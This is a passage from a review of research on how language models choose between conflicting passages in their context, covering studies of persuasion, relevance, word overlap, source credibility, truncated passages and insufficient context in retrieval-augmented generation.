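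The same model's answers were also less susceptible to context when the entity was familiar. Susceptibility was significantly lower for real entities than for invented ones on 73 of the 122 open questions and 61 of the 122 yes/no questions. It tended to fall as an entity and its answer appeared together more often in the training data, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). The smallest model showed no difference between real and invented entities, perhaps because it had learned too little about either.

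A later study, *When to Trust Context* (2025), found a similar pattern in six other models, both open and closed. The models followed incorrect context more often when their stored knowledge of a fact was missing or uncertain than when it was strong.

### Web pages on disputed questions

A one-line statement about a capital is very different from a web page. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) used real web pages on disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer.

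GPT-4 wrote the yes/no questions. A second model turned each into statements for and against, and Wan and colleagues searched Google for both, taking up to 20 pages for each side. Two models labelled the answer each page supported, and the researchers kept only pages whose labels agreed. From each page they took the 512-token extract most similar to the question, and dropped the page if that extract was not similar enough.

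They then gave a model one extract for "yes" and one for "no" and told it to answer using only those texts. An extract's win rate is the share of its contests in which the model gave the extract's answer. Each extract faced at least five opponents, and each pair appeared in both orders, since models may favour whichever text comes first. For Llama 2 Chat, one of the five models, 912 extracts met the five-opponent minimum.

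In four of the five models, extracts won more often when their embeddings were closer to the question's. The exception was GPT-4, but the analysis for that model included only 38 extracts. Extracts that shared long word sequences with the question also won more often, though this relationship was weaker. Readability and variety of vocabulary made no difference.

A correlation like this could have many causes, so Wan and colleagues also edited the "yes" extracts and measured the change in win rate. To change an extract's credibility or style, they added scientific references or a made-up author's name and phone number, or rewrote the text in more objective, technical or confident language. To make an extract more relevant, they added keywords, a sentence that made its answer obvious, or an opening line stating that the text was about the question. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!"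 to the end.

The relevance edits raised the win rate substantially compared with the control, while the other edits had little effect or lowered it. Wan and colleagues conclude that models rely too heavily on relevance and largely ignore signs of credibility that people find important.

One relevance edit, the sentence that makes the answer obvious, also adds a claim, for example that producing a bottle of water takes more water than the bottle holds. A model might reasonably count that claim as evidence. The edit that adds an opening line about the question gives no fact about aspartame or bottled water, so its effect is much better evidence that models overrate superficial signs of relevance.

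The credibility edits were not a very fair test either. Wan and colleagues asked a model to add scientific references without supplying any, so it probably invented some of them, and a careful reader would be right to ignore those. The comparison with people also rests on earlier studies of how people judge websites, since nobody asked people to choose between these extracts.

### Real claims and retrieved evidence

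*A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) tested whether findings from artificial passages carry over to real ones. Its dataset, DRUID, combines 1,329 claims from fact-checking sites with 5,490 pieces of evidence, most from Google and Bing searches and the rest from the fact-checkers' own summaries. Annotators marked whether each piece was relevant and whether it supported or refuted the claim. About half of the passages from the searches took no clear position or contained too little information to settle the claim.

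The models, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, had to label each claim "True", "False" or "None", with and without the evidence. Hagström and colleagues criticize measures like the persuasion score because answers can change in ways unrelated to the evidence. Their own score, accumulated context usage (ACU), takes the change in probability of each of the three answers and divides it by the largest possible change in that direction. It then averages the three results, counting a change as positive if it fits the evidence and negative if it does not.

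Suppose a model judging a claim gives 60% to "True", 20% to "None" and 20% to "False" without any evidence, and 30%, 10% and 60% when given evidence that refutes the claim. "True" and "None" each lost half their probability, and "False" gained 40 of a possible 80 points, so the ACU is 0.5. If the evidence had made the model more confident that the claim was true, the ACU would have been negative, but a persuasion score could still have been positive.

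Hagström and colleagues compared DRUID with CounterFact, which uses templates, and ConflictQA, which consists largely of text written by language models. On these two artificial datasets, the models used supporting evidence much more than refuting evidence, and refuting evidence often pushed them in the wrong direction. On DRUID, refuting evidence rarely had this effect, but supporting evidence also had less influence. The artificial data also exaggerated how often evidence contradicts a model's initial answer. Llama's initial answers conflicted with 97% of the supporting evidence in CounterFact and 58% in DRUID.

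In ConflictQA, supporting passages that shared more words with the claim had more influence, but in DRUID word overlap predicted very little of a passage's influence. References to outside sources mattered little in either dataset, which agrees with Wan and colleagues' findings.

*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) supports the result on overlap in a larger comparison of 11 models, including GPT-4.1, on DRUID, CounterFact and questions with Wikipedia passages. When the models ran normally, the correlation between word overlap and use of the context was never stronger than −0.13 on DRUID and the Wikipedia questions.

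*CUB* also casts doubt on how widely the familiarity result applies. On CounterFact, models that were more confident of an answer beforehand were less likely to accept a context that contradicted it (a correlation of −0.44). The correlation was 0.09 with Wikipedia passages altered to contradict the model, and on DRUID it was 0.26, in the opposite direction from CounterFact. The DRUID figure is hard to interpret because the right response to many of those passages was "None".

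The weak role of word overlap in DRUID does not directly contradict Wan and colleagues. Their strongest predictor was embedding similarity, while Hagström and colleagues counted shared words. Wan and colleagues also compared extracts in pairs, and the more influential extract in a pair may still have little influence alone. Both studies used search results that were already close to the question, so closeness varied less and a correlation was harder to detect.

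The source of the evidence was more informative, as both models made more use of refuting evidence when it came from a fact-checking site. Fact-checking articles usually address the claim directly, so this may be an effect of relevance that word overlap doesn't measure. But these articles are also assertive and to the point, and Hagström and colleagues stress that their correlations do not establish causes.

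### Relevance or shared words

Relevant passages tend to share words with the question, so it is hard to tell from natural text whether a model is responding to the relevance or to the shared words. *What Gets Cited* (Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar, 2026) separated the two in an experiment with product reviews. The researchers made pairs of reviews that differed in one respect, gave both to a model as search results, and recorded which one it cited first. They ran 252,000 trials with six models.

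In some pairs, one review was about the wrong products. In others, both reviews contained the same facts, but one lacked key words from the user's query. The table gives the odds that a model cited the version named in the first column before the other. Odds of 40 mean it did so in 98% of trials, and odds of 2.1 mean 68%.

| Version | GPT-5.2 | Range across six models |
|---|---|---|
| On topic, not off topic | Over 10,000 | 221 to over 10,000 |
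| Contains the query's words | 40.0 | 6.0 to 40.0 |
| Confident, not hedged | 4.8 | 2.7 to 754 |
| Backs claims with evidence | 2.1 | 2.1 to over 10,000 |
| Neutral, not promotional | 2.1 | 1.3 to 362 |

The models almost always favored the on-topic review. When two reviews gave the same facts, the models also tended to favor the one that contained the query's words. This is the clearest sign in these studies that word overlap has an effect of its own.

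The results for evidence are more mixed than Wan and colleagues' conclusion suggests. The three GPT models gave more weight to the query's words than to supporting evidence, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Kimi K2 Thinking did the reverse. Some estimates are unstable, especially the very large ones. The first source cited also may not be the one that most influenced the answer.

Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, reviewed 45 studies on how web pages get into AI-generated answers. Relevance to the query and position in the context had the most reproducible effects, while stuffing a page with keywords had no effect or a negative one. This seems to conflict with Wan and colleagues' experiment, in which adding keywords was among the edits that helped. Perhaps including the query's words helps a passage, but repeating them adds little. Many of the reviewed studies also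 used different measures from Wan and colleagues, such as citations or the share of an answer that a page received.

### When the source has a name

Wan and colleagues left out web addresses, so their models could not tell a government site from a blog unless the text itself showed which it was. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested the effect of naming the source. They gave 13 open-weight models two tables with conflicting facts about an invented person, place or other entity, and attributed each table to an invented source.

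All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one without. Eleven preferred tables from government agencies and newspapers to tables from private individuals and social media users. So models respond to credibility when a label makes it explicit. However, repeating the claim of a less credible source could reverse the preference, even though the repetition added no evidence. The tables were equally relevant, so the experiment does not show whether models would prefer a more credible source to a more relevant one.

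### Persuasion or good judgment

The persuasion score does not distinguish a model that is gullible from one that has learned something from a passage. Someone who has never heard of a country has good reason to believe a sentence about its capital, while someone who knows Germany well has good reason to doubt the sentence about Munich. A sensible reader would therefore be easier to persuade about unfamiliar entities, as models are. Similarly, a web page that directly addresses a question may be better evidence than one that mentions it in passing.

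One way to distinguish the two is to test good and bad arguments separately. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, a 2025 study of nine models, did this over three rounds of conversation. After misleading arguments on a general knowledge test, even the most resistant model, GPT-4o, kept its correct answer in only 27% of cases. GPT-4o was also slow to accept valid corrections on safety questions, so a model can be too easily persuaded in one area and too resistant to correction in another.

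In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) used a problem in which a reader can calculate how much weight each source deserves. They gave models two conflicting reports, one from a source that had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other from a source that had been right in 4 of 8. They then swapped the two track records and measured how often the model's choice changed with them.

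They did not mark either choice as correct, but under simple assumptions the better source's report is more likely to be true. Suppose exactly one of the two reports is true, both were equally likely beforehand, and the sources make mistakes independently at their past rates. The odds that the better source's report is the true one are then (7/8 × 1/2) to (1/8 × 1/2), or 7 to 1. A model making its best guess should always choose that report, so swapping the sources' records should change its choice every time.

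GPT-6 Sol made full use of the sources' records, with an effect of 100 percentage points. The effect was 88 points for Kimi-K2.6, 33 for Claude Opus 4.7, 6 for GPT-5.4 and zero for Qwen3.8-27B. When asked directly, all five models identified the source with the better record at least 98% of the time, so most of them could identify the more reliable source but did not fully use that information.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models treat a repeated report as new evidence. In Qwen3.5-27B, repeating a report changed the share of choices by only 2 points, while a second report based on a separate observation changed it by 59 points more than a second speaker passing on the first report did. That is a sensible distinction, unlike the response to repetition that Schuster and colleagues found in older models. But the order of the reports in the prompt shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by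 44 points, even when the timing of the events stayed the same. GPT-6 Sol's choices hardly changed with the order.

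## Choosing between two conflicting passages

When two passages in a prompt conflict, a model usually has no track record for either source, so it has to choose from the text alone. *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, by Tan and colleagues (2024), is the main study of this choice and the main source for the claim that models rely more on passages that finish their line of thought. The study sets Wikipedia passages against passages that a language model wrote. The models it tested, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2, all date from 2023, so its figures may not hold for current systems.

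Some question-answering systems of that time retrieved one passage from a collection and had a model write another from its parametric knowledge, so that each might supply what the other lacked. Tan and colleagues noticed that these systems sometimes gave wrong answers to questions that the same model could answer from the retrieved passage alone.

### Building the conflicts

The questions came from two standard collections, Natural Questions (12,367 questions) and TriviaQA (20,150). For each question, a retriever supplied the top-ranked 100-word block of Wikipedia. Tan and colleagues then asked a language model for a background text that answers the question, which served as the rival passage. Without a length limit, models often wrote more than 250 words. Since length might affect the choice, the researchers asked for a set number of words and adjusted it until the two kinds of passage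 differed in average length by less than 3%.

The model under test, called the reader, then answered each question twice, once from each passage. A question stayed in the experiment only if each passage contained the answer the reader took from it and exactly one of the two answers was correct. When GPT-4 was both the reader and the writer of the generated passages, 1,883 questions from the Natural Questions dataset remained. The answer from the generated passage was correct for 1,120 of them, and the answer from the retrieved passage was correct for the other 763.

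One TriviaQA question asks what the Allies in the First World War called the defence line that the Germans knew as the Siegfried Line. The retrieved passage gives the correct answer, the Hindenburg Line, then turns to a second Siegfried Line and breaks off mid-sentence. The generated passage gives the wrong answer, "Westwall", in its first sentence. It then describes bunkers and tank traps, and ends by explaining where the two names came from. It also says the line was built between 1936 and 1940, so a careful reader could tell that it describes a line from the wrong war.

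### A preference for generated passages

Finally, the reader answered each question with both passages in the prompt, in random order. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when each model read passages it had written.

| Reader | Natural Questions, generated passage right | Natural Questions, retrieved passage right | TriviaQA, generated passage right | TriviaQA, retrieved passage right |
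|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.34 | 17.69 | 94.57 | 19.09 |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.85 | 14.94 | 94.14 | 18.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 90.22 | 18.64 | 92.12 | 20.28 |
| Llama 2 7B | 70.77 | 21.51 | 81.17 | 22.16 |

Each reader was tested only on questions it had already answered correctly from the retrieved passage alone. Adding one false passage of about the same length lowered GPT-4's score from 100% to 17.69%.

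DiffGR, the measure introduced earlier, expresses the preference as a single number. In one set of questions on which the retrieved passage was right, 67.83% of GPT-3.5's answers followed the generated passage and 12.91% the retrieved one:

DiffGR = (67.83 − 12.91) / (67.83 + 12.91) = 54.92 / 80.74 ≈ 0.68

A model that always answered correctly would score −1 on these questions. DiffGR excludes the roughly 18% of GPT-3.5's answers that matched neither passage nor the answer it gave without any context. These answers could not reverse the result, because even if all of them came from the retrieved passage in different words, that passage's share would rise only to about 31%.

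On Natural Questions, GPT-4 followed the generated passage 91% of the time when that passage was right and 74% of the time when it was wrong. It answered about 61.5% of the 1,883 questions correctly, only slightly more than the 59.5% it would have answered correctly by always following the generated passage.

Since GPT-4's own passages were right more often than the retrieved ones, favouring them was reasonable. But passages by Llama 2 7B, the smallest model in the study, were right in only 600 of the 2,227 cases (27%) where they conflicted with retrieved passages and GPT-4 was the reader. Tan and colleagues examined 545 of the cases in which the Llama passage was wrong, all of them questions on which GPT-4's unaided answer matched neither passage. GPT-4 still followed the Llama passage in 62% of these and the retrieved passage in 26%.

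Poor retrieval does not explain it either. With Llama 2 7B as reader and writer, DiffGR was 0.50 for the usual retriever, 0.51 for an older keyword-based one, and still 0.47 for passages people had identified as containing the answer.

In Tan and colleagues' data, the order of the passages changed the strength of the preference for the generated passage but did not remove it. On TriviaQA, GPT-3.5's DiffGR was 0.68 when the generated passage came first and 0.56 when it came second. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also reports a preference for earlier text. That paper covers six types of conflict, including outdated facts, ambiguous questions and misinformation.

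### Agreement with what the model already knows

A passage that a model wrote itself may simply repeat what the model learned in training. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* that models favour passages that agree with what they learned in training, which they called confirmation bias.

Xie and colleagues asked eight models questions without any context and had each model write a short background text supporting its answer. ChatGPT then wrote a passage supporting a different answer. In one pair, the first passage explains why Paris was the capital of the Kingdom of France, and the second describes Néma as the capital, with a royal palace and a listing on an official government website. A separate model checked that each passage supported its answer. The researchers also dropped any question on which a model changed its answer after reading its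 own passage, since its knowledge was evidently not firm.

Their measure is the memorization ratio:

M = f_m / (f_m + f_c)

Here f_m is how often the model gives its original answer and f_c is how often it gives the rival one. On PopQA, a collection of questions about people, places and other entities, the models nearly always gave up their original answers when the prompt contained two passages supporting the rival answer and none supporting the original. The ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4. With one passage supporting each answer, it rose to 43.0% for ChatGPT and 65.4% for GPT-4.

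Most of this rise would occur without any bias, although Xie and colleagues treat it as a sign of strong confirmation bias. A neutral reader would also move from near 0% to 50% once the prompt contained a passage for each side. A ratio above 50% does indicate a preference for the original answer. GPT-4's ratio was above 50% and reached 80% for questions about the most popular entities, but ChatGPT's was slightly below 50%, and the average across all eight models was about 54%.

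Even GPT-4's result could also be explained by a preference for its own writing, because GPT-4 wrote the passage supporting its original answer and ChatGPT wrote the conflicting one. For some models, the order of the passages mattered far more than prior knowledge. Llama 2 7B kept its original answer 33% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83% when it came second.

ChatGPT's ratio also depended on the amount of evidence, rising from 30% when one passage in three supported its original answer to 86% when two in three did. Adding unrelated passages to a conflicting pair had almost no effect on ChatGPT, which took its answer from the unrelated passages about 1% of the time. Llama 2 7B did so 2.6% of the time with one unrelated passage and 13.1% with three.

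To test whether confirmation bias could explain their result, Tan and colleagues asked each reader the questions without context. They kept only those for which the unaided answer, the generated passage's answer and the retrieved passage's answer were all different. For GPT-3.5, this left 457 of the 857 Natural Questions items on which the retrieved passage was right. The DiffGR was 0.66 before the filtering and 0.68 after it, the figure worked out above. GPT-3.5 gave its unaided answer in only 0.88% of cases.

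Agreement with the unaided answer therefore can't be the main cause. The filter may still miss other kinds of agreement, because a model's short answer doesn't reflect everything it learned. If GPT-3.5 gives one answer directly and another when it writes a background text, its training probably gave some support to both, so the generated passage could still fit its parametric knowledge better than a passage from Wikipedia does.

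### Whether authorship matters

The models in Tan and colleagues' study also preferred other models' passages to retrieved ones, though usually less strongly than they preferred their own. Models may recognize and favour machine-written prose, or machine-written passages may differ from retrieved ones in some other way that matters more.

In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) separated authorship from content by having models paraphrase human passages instead of writing new ones. They took 1,000 question-and-passage pairs from Natural Questions and 1,000 from MS MARCO, a collection of real search queries, and had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B paraphrase each passage. They also made false versions of every passage by replacing the correct answer with a plausible wrong one.

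When both passages contained the correct answer, neither model consistently preferred its own text. This is weak evidence, because Chen and colleagues had to ask the models which passage they had used, and models often report this incorrectly. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, asked Llama 3.1 70B which of about nine documents had most influenced its answer, then removed the documents one at a time to measure their actual influence. The model named the most influential document for only 26% of questions. Similarly, Wan and colleagues found little correlation between how convincing a model rated a passage and how often its answer followed that passage over a conflicting one.

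The tests with false passages are more informative because the answer shows which passage the model followed. If models favoured their own writing, they would follow the true passage less often when a person wrote it than when they wrote it themselves. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model followed the true passage.

| Model and questions | Human passage true, own passage false | Own passage true, human passage false |
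|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 70.3 | 70.9 |
| Llama 2 70B, Natural Questions | 81.4 | 81.0 |
| GPT-3.5, MS MARCO | 68.7 | 69.3 |
| Llama 2 70B, MS MARCO | 67.3 | 68.0 |

Swapping the authors changed the figures by less than one percentage point. Tan and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 as a reader, but there it followed the true retrieved passage only about 15% of the time. The results probably differ because the false passages were produced differently. A paraphrase keeps the structure and most of the content of the human original, while Tan and colleagues' generated passages were written from scratch to answer the question.

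In one exception, GPT-3.5 chose its own passage over the human-written one 64% of the time on Natural Questions when both were false. Authorship may therefore have some influence when a model has no better basis for choosing.

Machine authorship in itself also seems to make no difference to newer open models. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, gave four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters the same Wikipedia pages in 14 forms, some rewritten by language models and some shortened by other means. The rewritten pages gave no advantage over other pages that kept the answer equally often. Models from the Gemma and Llama families also did not favour text written by a larger member of their own family. But every page in a prompt had the same form, so the models never had to choose between human and machine text.

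Schuster and colleagues tested source labels separately from style by attributing one of two conflicting tables to "User" and the other to "AI Assistant". The results did not fit a general preference for machine sources. Smaller models tended to choose the assistant's table and larger ones the user's, except that the Gemma models chose the user's at every size.

### Similarity to the question

Passages generated to answer a question tend to repeat its words. Tan and colleagues compared each sentence of a passage with the question and used the highest similarity as the passage's score. On the TriviaQA questions for which the retrieved passage was right, the average Jaccard similarity, which measures word overlap, was 0.37 for generated passages and 0.18 for retrieved ones. The average BERTScore, which also accounts for similar meanings, was 0.90 for generated passages and 0.86 for retrieved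 ones.

They then calculated the gap for each question:

Δsim = (s_g − s_r) / (s_g + s_r)

where s_g is the generated passage's similarity to the question and s_r the retrieved passage's. After sorting the questions by this gap and dividing them into five equal groups, they found that DiffGR generally rose with it. The preference for generated text was strongest where that text resembled the question most closely by comparison with its rival.

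One question asks which city was the capital of Pakistan between 1959 and 1967, while Islamabad was under construction. The generated passage opens with a sentence that repeats the dates and most of the question's words but gives the wrong city, Karachi. The retrieved passage mentions a temporary move to Rawalpindi "in the early 60s", followed by a move to Islamabad. GPT-3.5 answered Karachi. The generated passage has a Jaccard similarity to the question of 0.47 and the retrieved passage 0.16, so Δsim is 0.31/0.63, or about 0.49.

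A person with only these two texts might well do the same. The Karachi sentence covers exactly the period in the question, while the Rawalpindi passage requires the reader to infer that "the early 60s" is close enough. Tan and colleagues themselves note that passages with high similarity often support an answer more directly, while those with low similarity require the reader to recognize synonyms or draw inferences. So the models may have been responding to how clearly a passage answers the question, and clearer passages tend to share more words with it.

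Varying only a passage's similarity to the question could have helped to separate these explanations. Tan and colleagues tried this but could not get models to write passages that answered the question without resembling it, so their evidence on similarity is correlational. Wan and colleagues found that just adding an opening line about the question made a web page more persuasive, which gives better reason to think that similarity has an effect of its own.

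Chen and colleagues found a similar effect in one of their two models. They had the models write passages directly from a question and its correct answer instead of paraphrasing a human text. GPT-3.5 reported relying on the tailored passage in 86% of cases on Natural Questions and 75% on MS MARCO. For Llama 2 70B, the figures were 38% and 57%. These percentages come from only 100 passages and again depend on the models' own reports, but they suggest that GPT-3.5 favored text written for the question, even though it had been neutral about paraphrases.

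The largest effect comes from changing the retrieved passage instead. *Align Documents to Questions* (2026) tests QREAM, a method that rewrites retrieved passages to fit the question, in Tan and colleagues' setting, where a correct retrieved passage conflicts with an incorrect generated one.

| Reader | Questions | Accuracy with original retrieved passage | Accuracy after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
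| Llama 3 | Natural Questions | 19.4% | 77.4% |
| Llama 3 | TriviaQA | 17.2% | 69.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Natural Questions | 16.1% | 72.6% |
| Mistral 7B | TriviaQA | 14.2% | 65.8% |

The scores before rewriting are close to those in Tan and colleagues' study, so the preference for generated passages also appears in Llama 3, a later model than any they tested. Much of this preference depends on presentation, since after rewriting the models followed the true passage in most cases, even though the false one was still in the prompt.

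However, rewriting a passage changes several properties at once. The new version may share more words with the question, state its answer earlier, omit off-topic sentences, and no longer start or end mid-sentence. The result is strong evidence that presentation determines which passage the model relies on in many of these conflicts, but it doesn't separate the effect of similarity from that of completeness.

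### Complete and truncated passages

The retrieved passages in Tan and colleagues' study often began or ended in the middle of a sentence, while the generated ones were complete short texts. To find out whether this mattered, Tan and colleagues compared three kinds of generated passage:

- **Natural:** the model wrote a text of about the required length and brought it to its own end.
- **Sentence-truncated:** the model wrote a longer text, and the researchers cut it at the end of a sentence near the required length. Its sentences were whole but its line of thought was unfinished.
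- **Truncated:** the researchers cut the longer text at the required length, even in the middle of a sentence.

Each kind competed with the same retrieved passage. The table gives DiffGR for questions on which the retrieved passage was right.

| Generated passage | GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | Llama 2 13B, Natural Questions | Llama 2 13B, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
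| Sentence-truncated | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Truncated | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

Among answers that match one of the two passages, the share that follow the generated one is (1 + DiffGR) / 2. For GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, this share was about 88% with natural passages and 74% with cut passages, whether the cut fell between sentences or in the middle of one. For Llama 2 13B on the same questions, it fell from 80% with natural passages to 63% with cuts between sentences and 61% with cuts mid-sentence.

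Breaking the last sentence therefore had almost no effect, but replacing a natural passage with a sentence-truncated one had a large effect in three of the four columns. Tan and colleagues conclude that models favour semantically complete passages, and they recommend better ways of dividing articles into passages.

In the remaining column, GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, the share fell only from 82% to 79%. That test had 181 questions, so the drop is about five answers, which could easily be chance. Completeness may also matter less when a passage resembles the question very closely. GPT-3.5's generated passages had an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.40 with these TriviaQA questions, compared with 0.17 for the Natural Questions ones.

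Tan and colleagues tried to rule out similarity as an explanation by using only questions on which the three generated versions differed by less than 0.05 in BERTScore. This limit is loose, since the average gap between generated and retrieved passages on TriviaQA was only about 0.04, but they report the same conclusions with a limit of 0.005. For GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, the natural and sentence-truncated versions also had identical average BERTScores, so similarity is unlikely to explain the fall from 0.75 to 0.49.

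A more serious problem is that the natural and truncated passages were different texts. The model wrote the natural passage to fit into about 100 words, while the truncated passage was the start of a much longer text. A writer limited to 100 words has to get to the point, but the first 100 words of a longer article may be mostly introduction. The two passages can therefore differ in how much information about the answer they contain, as well as in whether they are complete.

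In the Siegfried Line example, the natural passage ends by returning to the question and repeating that the Allies called the line the Westwall. The truncated passage breaks off while describing bunkers, before reaching any such conclusion. It also includes the odd claim that the Allies commonly called the German emperor "Siegfried". A reader might therefore trust the natural passage more because it repeats its answer or lacks the odd claim, rather than because it is complete.

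Repetition can make evidence more persuasive. Naphade gave four models documents that opposed their initial answers to yes/no questions. Several paraphrases of one document changed 70% to 77% of the answers, while documents with distinct evidence changed 63% to 68%. However, it took more paraphrases than distinct documents to change an answer. The effect may be smaller in some newer models, since Qwen3.5-27B hardly responded to a repeated report in the experiments on track records described earlier.

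Tan and colleagues also shortened only the generated passages, but their recommendation about dividing articles concerns retrieved passages. They assume that a retrieved passage would have more influence if it were complete. They tried to test this but could not change a retrieved passage's completeness without also changing its length or other properties.

Completeness cannot fully explain the preference for generated passages. When both passages were truncated in much the same way, GPT-3.5 still followed the generated one about three times as often as the retrieved one on Natural Questions. Similarity to the question may explain some of the remaining preference. The truncated generated passages still resembled the question more than the truncated retrieved ones did, and for both models the remaining preference was larger on TriviaQA, where that gap in similarity was wider.

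An experiment could isolate semantic completeness by using two versions of the earlier Tarnmouth passage. The first would give both reasons for closing the harbour. The second would say there were two reasons but give only one, replacing the other with an equally long sentence about the town. Both would give 1904 as the closing date in identical words, and each would be paired with the same passage giving a different date. If a model chose 1904 more often when given the first version, similarity, length and repetition of the answer could not be the cause.

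Xie and colleagues provide related evidence by comparing two kinds of false passage. They made the first kind by replacing the correct answer wherever it appeared in a passage the model had written. One of these edited passages said that London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. Models often kept their original answer after reading the edited passages, even when instructed to use them, but they readily accepted false passages that ChatGPT had written from scratch. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to the edited passages being less coherent. However, the edited passages also contained clues to the correct answer, and the newly written ones invented extra support for the false one, so models may have had good reason to reject the claim about London.

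No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the truncation test on newer models. The closest recent result comes from Ross and colleagues, who used the program LLMLingua2 to delete about half the words from Wikipedia pages. The remaining text was incoherent, but it still supported the correct answer in 98.5% of the pages known to contain that answer. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 79.0% for Qwen 3.5 9B, from 80.6% to 76.4% for Gemma 3 12B and from 80.0% to 77.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. It rose from 73.9% to 76.5% for Mistral Nemo, perhaps because that model did poorly with the full set of pages.

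These models could evidently find an answer in badly damaged text. But all five pages in each prompt were damaged in the same way, so the models never had to choose between a damaged page and an intact one. Models may still pass over a passage they could use on its own when the prompt also contains a better-written one, as they did with the retrieved passages in Tan and colleagues' study.

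## When a passage is cut off or lacks the answer

Tan and colleagues' truncation experiment used prompts in which two passages supported different answers. When a prompt has no such conflict, cutting off a passage matters mainly because it may remove information the model needs.

### What a cut removes

A cut can separate a pronoun from the name it stands for. Puspitasari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient RAG with Intent-Aware Retrieval and Semantics-Preserving Chunking*, give the example "He then announced his resignation shortly after the investigation concluded." The sentence is complete, but the reader can't tell who resigned. In another example, a passage begins "As a result, the policy was widely criticized by experts". The cut has removed the first half of the argument, in which the government abruptly raised fuel taxes.

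A missing qualification is harder to notice than missing earlier text, which words like "he" and "as a result" can reveal. In *A New HOPE*, Brådland, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) imagine a passage saying that Joe is allowed to exceed the speed limit because he is a professional driver. A separate passage adds that exceptions to the speed limit apply only in the daytime. A system that retrieves only the first passage may well tell Joe that he can speed at night, and nothing in that passage suggests that a condition is missing.

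A cut can also remove only part of the evidence. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) tests this in a decision encoder, a model that reads a text once and picks a label instead of writing an answer. One version of the model was right 28% of the time with none of the evidence, 48% with two fifths of it and 76% with all of it. Another version did about as well with three fifths of the evidence (45%) as with all of it (46%). Losing part of the evidence can therefore lower accuracy without removing all of the evidence's benefit, though chat models may behave differently.

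In practice, length limits can cut passages off. *Evidence Interfaces Shape How Retrieval-Augmented Readers Use Support* (2026) reports that a length limit cut short 140 of 1,000 prompts from MuSiQue, a collection of questions that require several facts. Up to 49 of the shortened prompts lost some of the supporting text.

Unnoticed cuts can distort research too. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) compares retrieved passages with a wiki compiled by a model. GPT-5.4 judged whether the cited text supported each claim, but the scoring script gave it only the first 1,500 characters of each cited passage. The cutoff affected 128 of 132 cited claims from the simplest retrieval system and none of the 241 from the wiki, whose excerpts were shorter. The researchers found the error through a human check and rescored the claims with the full passages.

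### Answering without enough information

When a model gives a wrong answer, either the context lacked the information or the model failed to use it. Joren and colleagues separated these cases by having Gemini 1.5 Pro label each context as sufficient or insufficient. They told it to list the smaller questions that lead to the answer, including any arithmetic, and to work through them before choosing a label.

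By these labels, the context was sufficient for 77% of questions in FreshQA, which comes with hand-picked web pages, but for only 45% in MuSiQue. Raising the limit on source text from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens made somewhat more contexts sufficient, but raising it to 10,000 made almost no further difference.

The clearest error rates come from the 115 hand-labelled questions mentioned earlier. The table shows percentages of responses.

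| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: wrong | Insufficient: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 40.4 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 15.4 | 61.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 36.5 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 19.2 | 73.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 34.6 | 55.8 |

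When the context was insufficient, the models abstained at least half the time. When they did answer, Gemini 1.5 Pro was wrong about four times out of five, and GPT-4o about two times out of five. Only 52 questions had insufficient context, so a gap of a few percentage points between models amounts to one or two answers. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may abstain more or less often.

The leading models did much better on the standard benchmarks, where they often answered correctly despite insufficient context. Labelling errors probably explain only a little of this, because Gemini's labels closely matched the human ones.

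Joren and colleagues think parametric knowledge is the main reason models can answer correctly when the context is insufficient. However, after the researchers removed the questions that models could answer without any context, the models still gave many correct answers. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, but incomplete information can also help. One question asks who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The context describes this as a video game and mentions that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, but never states that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. The context is insufficient by the definition, yet most people would answer "Walt Disney" with some confidence.

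### Complete but insufficient

Whether a passage is sufficient depends on the question, but whether it is semantically complete does not. Suppose someone asks when Tarnmouth, the invented town from earlier, closed its harbour. A passage can then have either property without the other:

| | Sufficient | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | "Tarnmouth closed its harbour in 1904 because silt had blocked the channel." | "Tarnmouth closed its harbour because silt had blocked the channel." |
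| Cut off | "Tarnmouth closed its harbour in 1904 for two reasons. Silt had blocked the channel." | "Tarnmouth closed its harbour for two reasons. Silt had blocked the channel." |

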